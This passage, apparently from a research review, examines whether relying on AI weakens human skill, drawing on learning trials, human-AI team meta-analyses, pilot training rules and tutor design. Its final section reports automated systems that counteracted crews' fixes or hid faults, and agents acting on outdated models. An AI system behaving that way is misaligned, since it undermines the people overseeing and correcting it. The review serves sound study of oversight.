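These students may have learned more than Shen and Tamkin's developers because of how they spent their time. Those using AI worked as long as those without it, about 33 minutes, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Another possible reason is that the test covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, whereas developers learn debugging largely by getting stuck.

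Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9 per cent, or roughly six people, had it do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better. These students chose how to use AI, but Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards particular uses, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores.

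In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no harm to unaided work among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. AI improved the replies of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83. When they then worked without AI, neither group did worse than people who had never had it, and the less educated group kept a small advantage of 0.17 standard deviations.

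But the follow-up came immediately and asked people to name the root cause of the same business problem and recall details of the case. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis carefully could answer well without having become any better at diagnosing the next problem. Among people who had used the AI heavily, those who had also put effort into the task themselves did much better on the follow-up, though again the effort was their own choice.

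Other trials have found different results for different workers, or no lasting effect. Contractor and Reyes report a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see what was good in the AI's drafts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which help improved people's performance at the time but had no effect on it afterwards.

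Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on learning with AI and found a modest benefit. AI raised scores on unaided tests by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments of this kind use specially designed tutors that withhold answers or limit what students can ask. The average is therefore weak evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot to finish an essay under deadline pressure.

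An earlier meta-analysis had reported a far larger benefit from ChatGPT, of 0.867 standard deviations. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) explains why it was retracted. Critics pointed out that the paper's chart implied an effect nearer to 0.5. They also found that the analysis included a retracted study, mislabeled studies, and studies too small to be reliable.

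### How long does the effect last?

Most of these trials tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem at that point may only be annoyed at losing the assistant, and might solve it easily the next morning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Short trials could also understate the harm if it builds up over years of missed practice.

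The longer-term evidence comes mostly from schools and colleges, and researchers did not randomly assign who used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, while the graph problems require them to move points and lines on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31.3 per cent in high schools and 9.0 per cent in middle schools, and there was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

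The researchers then looked at a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. When students took it without supervision, their odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85 per cent relative to graph problems. Under supervision, the odds fell by 25 per cent. A student who used to get 80 of 100 problems right has odds of 4 to 1, and a 25 per cent fall would reduce them to 3 to 1, or 75 right out of 100. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a drop from about 80 to about 60 per cent correct, which would be a fall of more than 60 per cent in the odds.

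Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use would explain both the rise and the fall, but the two results could have different causes. Students who copied answers from a chatbot during unsupervised tests would produce the rise, whatever they had learned beforehand. The fall under supervision might come from something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading. The estimate of that fall is based on 6,698 answers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers could not see who used AI or link a particular student's study habits to her test result. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

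Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked the results of 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared how results changed among students who started using AI and students who never did. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores in monthly exams, which students sat without AI, were 20 per cent lower.

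Scores eventually fell by 24 per cent in high school entrance exams and 18 per cent in college entrance exams, but the full decline took about two years to appear. A trial lasting a term or less would have missed most of it. Most of the decline was among the four-fifths of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost little.

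The size of these effects is a reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a student's marks over seven to nine subjects makes the differences between students look smaller, which makes the effect look larger in standard deviations. Measured within a subject, the effect is about half as large. That would still be very large compared with the median effect of 0.10 standard deviations in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, reported in a review that Contractor and Reyes cite.

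Part of the fall may therefore have another cause. A boy who is losing interest in school might start pasting his homework into a chatbot, but his exam results would have dropped anyway. The students also reported when they had started using AI, although teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps. About 80 per cent were using it by June 2025, so the comparison depends on the unusual minority who never started.

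The loss may also be shrinking. In early 2023, five months of AI use was associated with exam scores about 25 per cent lower. By June 2025 the difference was about 16 per cent, which suggests that students or their teachers were adapting.

Adults at work may adapt differently, because no exam forces them to find out what they know. A developer who learned little about Trio in her first half-hour might learn it a month later, when her program fails and she has to work out why, or she might paste the error into the chatbot again. Researchers would have to keep testing the same developers for a year or more, without AI and on unfamiliar faults, to find out which is more common.

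## Is the joint gain worth the lost independence?

Losing some independence may be worthwhile if the person and the machine do much better together, the machine is nearly always available, and failures without it are not especially harmful. Some philosophers add that certain skills are worth having even if nobody needs them to prevent a failure. The size of the joint gain depends partly on what researchers compare the pair with.

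### Does the pair do better than its members?

Researchers can compare a human-AI pair with the person alone, or with whichever member does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons, using 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better member. An organisation that cared only about results would therefore, on average, have done better to let the stronger member work alone.

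The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that produced both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
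|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews show why the choice of comparison matters. A website that could leave the decision to the AI would do better without the person, but if a person had to decide, the AI's help would raise accuracy by 14 percentage points.

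Most of these systems were older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a new meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results. Human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 tested people alone. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

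Some human-machine pairs perform better than either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. A person advised by a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the person and the model working alone. A conventional planning method supplied recommendations in every case.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when a human and a machine together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis, and then decides. If she keeps any answer they agree on, only their disagreements can make her final score differ from the AI's. She does better than the AI if she overrules it rightly more often than wrongly, and better than her own first judgement if she gives way to the AI rightly more often than wrongly.

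Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies. In three of them, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. In one of the others, radiologists reading knee scans overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Their final decisions were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the AI. In a study of growths in the bowel, doctors overruled the AI rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Their final decisions were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 77 per cent for their own first judgements.

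In all four studies where the pair failed to beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues' figures suggest that the doctors' main problem was stubbornness. In the knee study, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis against the AI's correct one 238 times, but gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three studies had the same imbalance. This fits less well with Campagner and colleagues' own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence for the trap, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and chose worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

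People might also do better if they could learn how reliable the AI is. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better member working alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs did about 0.3 better, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result.

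### What happens to knowledge the AI lacks?

A pair can beat the AI only if the person sometimes knows something the AI does not. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta's *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans* describes a 2021 experiment that tested what happens to this knowledge when people take advice. Participants sorted 100 photographs into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. The AI got 77 right. One group of 146 people worked alone, and another of 160 saw the AI's suggestion for each photograph.

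People did better with the AI's suggestions, but their answers became more alike, and they supplied fewer of the right answers that the AI had missed. The researchers used the term "unique human knowledge" for what people know and the AI does not. They compared the advised participants to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who are individually powerful but have no individuality.

The loss is easiest to see when people pool their answers. Equations that Fügener and colleagues later fitted to the data give roughly these accuracies:

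| AI's confidence in its answer | AI advice? | One person | Ten people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | Yes | 61% | 62% |
| 90% | No | 72% | 89% |
| 90% | Yes | 91% | 95% |

Ten people working alone make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when they pool their answers. If they have all seen the same AI suggestion, they tend to make the same mistake. This does little harm when the AI is confident and usually right. On the harder photographs, though, the advice raised each person's score by about one point but lowered the group's by about 20.

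The session took about an hour, so the participants had not forgotten anything. Someone who would have recognised the dog on her own accepted the AI's answer instead. If she did this for years, she would also lose practice at recognising dogs. But she may have no reason to stop, because the advice improves her own score and the loss appears only in the group's score.

Fügener and colleagues used the data to simulate the best way to divide the photographs between people and the AI, assuming as many people as photographs. The AI alone classified the 64 easiest, one person with AI advice classified each of the next 16, and several people without AI classified each of the 20 hardest. This arrangement was 19.5 percentage points more accurate than having one unaided person classify each photograph. Using only the AI gained 8.9 points, and giving everyone advice gained 11.7. People's ability to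 work unaided was therefore valuable even though the AI was always available.

Other research also suggests that people are most useful to a group when they think separately. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review evidence that when people see each other's judgements, the range of their opinions narrows, the group's error increases and its members become overconfident. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, people often knew the correct diagnosis when AI failed, and simulated groups that combined people with AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), scientists' theories varied more than those from AI models, and scientists gained more than the models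 did from pooling their predictions. The models may gain less because they learned from much of the same material.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Using more than 41,000 existing human judgements, they estimated that this arrangement was more accurate than advice in all ten of their datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, so it would cost more.

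The arrangement also depends on people being good at the task alone. Unaided people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right only 51 per cent of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance. Some forms of AI advice with explanations did better on this task.

### How often can the machine be absent?

A simple calculation shows how the machine's reliability affects the exchange. Suppose a lift engineer working alone fails to find the fault on 20 per cent of call-outs. With a diagnostic program, he fails on only 5 per cent. After some years of relying on the program, he fails on 40 per cent when it is unavailable.

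Let q be the share of call-outs on which he has to work without the program. On the others, a share of 1 − q, the program reduces his failure rate by 15 percentage points. When it is absent, his rate is 20 points higher than it would have been if he had never used it. If all failures count equally, the gain and the loss are equal when:

0.15 × (1 − q) = 0.20 × q

This gives q = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. If the program is absent on about 43 per cent of call-outs, his overall failure rate is back to 20 per cent. The program is worth having if it is absent less often than that.

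Failures without the program may be much more serious, though. Perhaps it tends to go down during power cuts, when people are trapped in lifts. If each of those failures costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the equation becomes:

0.15 × (1 − q) = 20 × 0.20 × q

Now q = 0.15 / 4.15, so the limit falls to about 3.6 per cent. In 1,000 call-outs, the program would be absent on 36 and would prevent about 145 ordinary failures on the other 964. On the 36, he would have about 7 more failures than if he had kept his skill. Each is as bad as 20 ordinary failures, so together they would cancel the gain. He would have failed on about another 7 of the 36 even with his skill, so those don't count against the program.

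In general, the limit is G / (G + kL), where G is the reduction in the failure rate when the machine is present, L is the increase when it is absent, and k is how many times as harmful a failure is in its absence.

| Cost of a failure without the machine (k) | Highest acceptable share of absences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

The calculation assumes that the engineer has already lost the skill. In his first month with the program, he might still fail on only 20 per cent of the call-outs he handles without it, so a short trial would show a benefit and almost no loss of skill. The formula also treats each absence as a separate event, but one network failure could leave every engineer in a city without the program on the same night, and none of them could call a colleague who still had the skill.

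An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The company saves money on ordinary repairs, while the people in the stuck lift suffer much of the harm. The engineer may find it harder to get a job with a firm that doesn't use the program. The calculation also compares only two careers, one with the program and one without it, when he could use the program but also practise without it.

### Are some skills no longer worth keeping?

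If nobody will need a skill again, L hardly matters. Horse riding is the usual example.

A good general argument supports this example. Keeping a skill takes time, and an engineer who practised everything his predecessors could do would have little time to learn anything new. People also depend on one another for most of what they need, and few would criticise a surgeon for being unable to bake bread or repair a boiler. If relying on a baker is sensible, it is hard to see why relying on an equally dependable machine should be a failing.

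When people rely on a baker, someone still knows how to bake and can teach others, but if every engineer relies on the same program, eventually nobody may know how to find a fault without it. A society can manage with a few people who have a skill, provided they get enough work to keep it, but it is in a much weaker position if nobody has it.

Riding also differs from many of the skills that AI may replace, because drivers do not need to ride when their cars break down. If the diagnostic program fails, someone still has to find the fault in the lift. The comparison with riding works best for skills that people would not need even if the new technology failed.

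### Has the ability moved rather than vanished?

Supporters of the extended mind theory, which holds that something outside the body can be part of a person's mind, could object to testing the engineer without his program. If the program is part of his mind, he can still find faults, and his failure rate is 5 per cent rather than 40.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, makes the stronger claim that lasting gains come when AI becomes an internal part of a person's thinking. Tong presents this as a framework for combining earlier theories. The claim would need a test comparing people who use AI this way with people who treat it as an adviser.

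Margondai and colleagues argue that AI models fit the extended mind theory badly. The theory requires people to trust a resource more or less automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook. People who use a language model well consult it and check its answers instead, because it can be confidently wrong. Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. An extender does not require automatic trust, but its risks include users losing the ability it extends and being manipulated.

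This objection weakens as AI becomes more reliable. If a program were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, checking every answer could waste more time than it saved, and it might be reasonable to trust the program without checking.

Even if the extended mind theory is right, it does not change the break-even calculation, because the engineer fails on 40 per cent of call-outs without the program whether his ability has disappeared or moved into it. But the theory may change the remedy. If the program is part of his mind, taking it away is more like injuring him than ending a subscription. That would be a reason to guarantee his access to the program and keep a backup, and perhaps to spend less on practice without it.

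### Are some skills valuable in themselves?

So far, the engineer's skill has mattered only because it prevents failures. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), argues that people also need practice to develop moral skill. Her view draws on Aristotle, who thought people become good by repeatedly doing what good people do. Machines that take over care of the sick or decisions in war may therefore leave people fewer chances to learn to act well.

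A woman helps her elderly father dress, and over several months she learns when he wants help and when he would rather struggle with the buttons himself. If a robot dresses him instead, he may be just as well dressed, but she may never learn to tell when he wants help and when he doesn't.

Moral skill also differs from the engineer's skill in that people use it in so many situations. The woman's patience with her father might make her a better friend or manager. People also need moral judgement to decide which tasks to give to machines. If they lost enough of it, they might not recognise that they had given machines too many tasks.

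Practice can also make people worse. A daughter who has not slept properly for a year may learn resentment instead of patience, and a machine that lifted her father at night might help her be kinder during the day. Vallor allows that technology can improve moral skill as well as weaken it. Her argument rests mainly on a theory of how character develops, and it would be hard to test with a measure like the detection rates that colonoscopy researchers use.

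In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher considers a broader worry, that people who leave their thinking to digital assistants will degenerate. He does not accept this as a general reason to avoid assistants. A person may lose little by handing over thinking that is only a means to an end, such as working out which train to catch. Other thinking is valuable partly because the person does it. An anniversary message may mean less to the person who receives it if an assistant wrote and sent it, however well it reads. Danaher also points out that people short of money or time often have little attention to spare, and an assistant could free some of it.

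The worry about degeneration is most serious when the losses add up. Handing over any one task, such as looking up train times, making shopping lists, writing letters or planning holidays, may be harmless, but someone who hands over all of them may lose the habit of thinking things through. A break-even calculation for each task could show a net gain from using the machine every time and still miss this general loss. However, research on offloading has not established that such a loss occurs.

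In a 2016 essay, David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, offered a way to avoid some of these losses. He distinguished complementary tools, which leave people more capable after the tool is gone, from competitive tools, which replace an ability. Expert users of an abacus can learn to picture the beads and calculate without it. A calculator, in his view, gives the answer without teaching the user to find it. If the diagnostic program worked like an abacus, the engineer's unaided failure rate might fall from 20 to 15 per cent, leaving no loss to weigh against the gain.

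The calculator is a doubtful example of a tool that weakens skill, because it helped students in classroom studies. A tool's effect on skill depends on how people use it as well as on its design. Tools that teach may also be slower, and few accountants would exchange a spreadsheet for an abacus, even if the abacus improved their mental arithmetic.

### Does checking a machine take the same skill?

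Many organisations require a person to check a machine's work. If checking needs the skill that the machine replaces, the joint gain depends on the person keeping some independence, even when the machine is always available.

Some evidence suggests that people with more skill of their own also do better with AI. *Beyond AI advice* includes five studies in which the same people judged cases with and without advice. Berger and colleagues found that people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with an AI adviser. In another study, cited by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy fell too.

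People who do well alone may be more careful, which would also help them when they have advice. But in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it. They worked with the AI in conversation, so a high score could reflect how much of the work they left to it. By contrast, someone who has to accept or reject a single recommendation relies more on her own judgement of the case.

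The opposing view is that checking an answer is a separate skill from producing one. Campagner and colleagues link the ability to correct an AI to a "second-order competence", knowing how far to trust oneself and the machine in a particular case. People might learn this from feedback without being able to do the whole task. An editor can catch an implausible plot without being able to write a novel. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. If the program's diagnosis is a worn door sensor, the engineer can replace the sensor and see whether the lift runs.

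This argument is strongest where there is a quick test that does not rely on the old skill. It is weaker for a doctor who doubts an AI's reassurance about a scan, because she cannot safely wait to see whether the patient develops cancer. She has to look at the scan again, and what she sees will depend on how well she can read it.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish between deciding what outcome to aim for and verifying that a piece of work is good. A hospital manager can decide that missed cancers are worse than false alarms without being able to read a scan. That kind of judgement may survive automation, but they expect the ability to verify work to fade without practice.

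When the machine is much stronger, it may be better to remove the human checker than to preserve her skill. In a trial that Margondai and colleagues cite, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. They also cite Green's review of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight and that the policies may create a false sense of security. But an average does not show who should handle each case. If people often know the answer when AI fails, removing them from every case would lose those correct answers.

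Suppose the engineer's program alone gives a wrong diagnosis on 10 per cent of call-outs and he catches half of its mistakes, so the pair fails on 5 per cent. If he loses skill and catches only a fifth, the pair will fail on 8 per cent. The highest acceptable share of call-outs without the program then falls from 43 to about 38 per cent if all failures count equally, and from 3.6 to 2.9 per cent if failures without the program count 20 times as much. But if he catches mistakes by running the lift after each repair, he may still catch half of them however bad he becomes at finding faults himself.

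## Which ways of working together keep people skilled?

Few of the arrangements meant to keep people skilled have been tested by measuring what people can do alone afterwards. The best evidence concerns AI tutors that withhold answers, and so far it shows mainly that they avoid harming people's skills. Aviation regulators recommend the most obvious remedy, regular practice without the machine, but nobody seems to have tested their rules in a trial. Engineers who study joint systems have mostly tried to keep the human-machine pair in control, which may do little for the person's skill.

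### Flying by hand on purpose

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially whole flights. The captain should decide when, taking account of the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience.

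The guidance covers mental skills as well as handling. For example, pilots may practise without the moving map or the flight computer. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had the most trouble with this kind of work. The FAA also warns that pilots know many standard exercises so well that their results may not reveal their skill. It suggests less familiar ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

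This guidance is voluntary, but airlines must follow a narrower US rule. *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Such readings misled nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, so this practice addresses a real weakness. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the requirement applies to recurrent training as well as to new pilots.

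The European regulator is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a non-binding bulletin, also encourages pilots to practice flying manually, but advises airlines to assess carefully when they can do so on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

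EASA wants airlines to use flight data to check whether hand-flying makes flights less precise. This is sensible, but it may discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear monitoring software will flag their deviations. It also reports that at one large airline, 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Those pilots probably need the most practice, but they also have the most reason to avoid it because the software is more likely to flag them.

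### Does manual practice work?

The main evidence that manual practice keeps pilots skilled is that those who had practiced more flew more accurately in *Flying the Needles* and in the earlier study by Haslbeck and colleagues. But pilots who enjoy hand-flying may both do it more often and be better at it.

Regulators also do not know how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. To find a suitable amount, an airline could ask a random half of its pilots to fly one arrival a week without the flight computer, then test everyone on an unfamiliar fault in the simulator a year later.

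What pilots practise may matter as much as how long they practise. In *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance*, researchers tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during a simulated manual approach. Those who flew unstable approaches looked too much or too little at various instruments. Feedback on where they were looking might help them more than another hour of the same flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Woods told a pilots' safety forum in 2012 that pilots needed more practice with non-routine situations. He thought initial training was getting easier while the long-term growth of expertise lagged.

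Other professions are considering the same remedy. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically, as pilots are. This is reasonable, but experience in aviation has not proven that the policy works.

Practising on real patients also puts them at risk, unlike practising in a simulator. The radiologist in the earlier example finds 94 of every 100 tumours with her program and 70 without it. If she read a tenth of her scans without the program and nobody checked her readings, she would miss about 2.4 more tumours in every 100. A hospital could avoid this by having her practise on old scans with known diagnoses.

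### A chatbot that gives hints

Designers can also build an assistant that leaves some of the work to the person. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem resembled one they had seen in practice.

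The researchers assigned each class to practise with textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints. Both chatbots used GPT-4, but the hint-giving one also had each problem's correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and teachers' advice on responding to them. It was instructed to ask students what they had already tried, give away as little as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. For example, if a student was stuck finding the equation of a line parallel to another, it was supposed to ask what he knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

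| Group | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's score in the table is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 percentage points lower in the exam than the textbook group, a relative fall of 17 per cent. The hints removed nearly all of this harm. But students who had hints did no better in the exam than the textbook group, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice.

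The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. Students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it was right only about half the time when the researchers tested it with that question. However, its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not significantly affect how students did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think that most students were copying answers rather than learning wrong methods. If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not fix this and might make copying more attractive.

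Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those given hints thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

### Making hints more useful

A hint helps only if the student uses it to think. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried to encourage this by requiring some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so that a student who got through one question without understanding it would get stuck on the next. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used the same mathematics platform, with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers, and with or without the three-in-a-row rule.

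The rule alone made students practise more, but it did not clearly improve their scores on a test a week later. Among students who had to follow the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the main practised material than those without it. They did no better on the corresponding unpractised material, so the gain probably came from the practice rather than a difference between the groups. The gain was only marginally significant, but it is more encouraging than the Turkish result because it lasted a week.

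Teachers can also try to change how students use an assistant without rebuilding it. Gallegos found that guidance on using a course assistant for learning raised university students' final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Another option is to change the order of the problems. In a trial described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, all the students had the same chatbot, but for some of them, software used their code and conversations to determine when they were ready for harder problems. Those students did better on the final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence.

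These experiments studied learners, so they are better evidence about failure to acquire skills than about loss of existing skills. A chatbot that refuses to give answers would also be unsuitable for much professional work. For example, a radiologist's patient needs to know what the program found, even if the radiologist would learn more from a hint.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

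The radiologist could write down her own diagnosis before the program shows her its findings. She would then practise on every scan, and the program could still catch tumours she had missed. The hospital would also have a record of how well she does alone, so it could notice a decline without a separate test.

No trial has clearly shown that this preserves skill. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, people who spent more of their time working before they asked for help tended to improve more, but they chose how long to wait. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested a related requirement. In that study, 334 university students preparing for an economics exam received either a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or an AI tutor with no restriction. According to 190researchblog's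 summary, unrestricted access improved learning, which is a reason to doubt that people always need to start alone. But reading first demands less than answering first, because a student can read a chapter without trying to solve anything.

The main drawback is the extra time. Suppose the radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan alone and four with the program. If she reads it alone and then spends a minute comparing her findings with the program's, each scan takes eleven minutes, and the program no longer saves her any time. If she does this for a random fifth of her scans and reads the rest with the program, the average is 5.4 minutes. In the simple practice model, reading a fifth of her scans unaided would keep her skill at about 0.44, compared with 0.80 if she read them all unaided.

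She may also dislike the requirement. With 60 scans waiting, she might type "normal" just to see the program's answer, which would give her no practice and make the hospital's record useless. Many people would probably be tempted to do the same, since most people who had AI in the second fractions experiment used it mainly to get answers.

Even people who give a sincere first answer could become too attached to it. In Campagner and colleagues' knee-scan example, radiologists made their own diagnosis first, and they kept a wrong one far more often than they gave up a correct one. The study does not show whether they would have been less stubborn if they had seen the AI's answer first. But a hospital that had doctors diagnose first to preserve their skill would need to check whether this also led them to reject good advice.

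### Seeing what the machine will do, and changing it

Engineers who study joint systems often recommend two other safeguards, observability and directability. A machine is observable if a person can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable if she can redirect it. Better observability might have helped the crew at Toulouse, who did not notice that the autopilot had changed mode.

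Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2010), point out that these safeguards require people and machines to have matching abilities. If a person needs to follow a robot's progress, the robot must be able to report its status. If the person can help choose a route, the robot's navigation software must be able to accept that help. Designers who concentrate on making a robot work alone may leave out both abilities. Johnson and colleagues compare this to music, where playing a duet takes more than playing the same notes as a soloist.

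Interdependence analysis is a way to find out which abilities a particular system needs. The analyst goes through the work task by task and asks who depends on whom. Suppose that a robot brings boxes to a warehouse worker, who packs them. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Who usually does it | Who could take over | What the partners need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next order | Robot's software | Worker | The worker can see the next three orders and change their sequence |
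| Lifting heavy boxes | Robot | Nobody | The worker can see when the robot is about to move and can stop it |
| Packing fragile goods | Worker | Nobody | The robot waits until the worker has finished |

*Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* (Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues, 2022) combines this method with another safety analysis and sets out a five-step procedure. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a hypothetical warehouse, which shows how to use it but not whether it prevents accidents or preserves skill.

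This kind of analysis could also become out of date. The table lists the worker as a backup for choosing orders. That may be true when the analyst writes it, but after three years of accepting the software's choices, she may no longer know which customers can wait. An analyst could add a column for when she last did the task alone.

### Coordinating with AI agents

Woods's slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (December 2025) apply similar ideas to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Woods argues that more capable agents will get more authority, so their mistakes will have larger consequences. An agent may act correctly according to its model of the world when that model is out of date. Agents and people may also depend on each other in ways that none of the people fully understand. Woods concludes that designers should test how well the whole group coordinates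 when something disrupts its work.

He draws on a new analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to fix a problem or hid faults in other automated systems. Crews could not always tell which system had authority over which function, and control sometimes passed to them late and abruptly. But the crews were also central to resolving these problems, by changing which systems were on and what those systems were doing. All 18 cases involved an incident or accident, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crews and automation work together without trouble.

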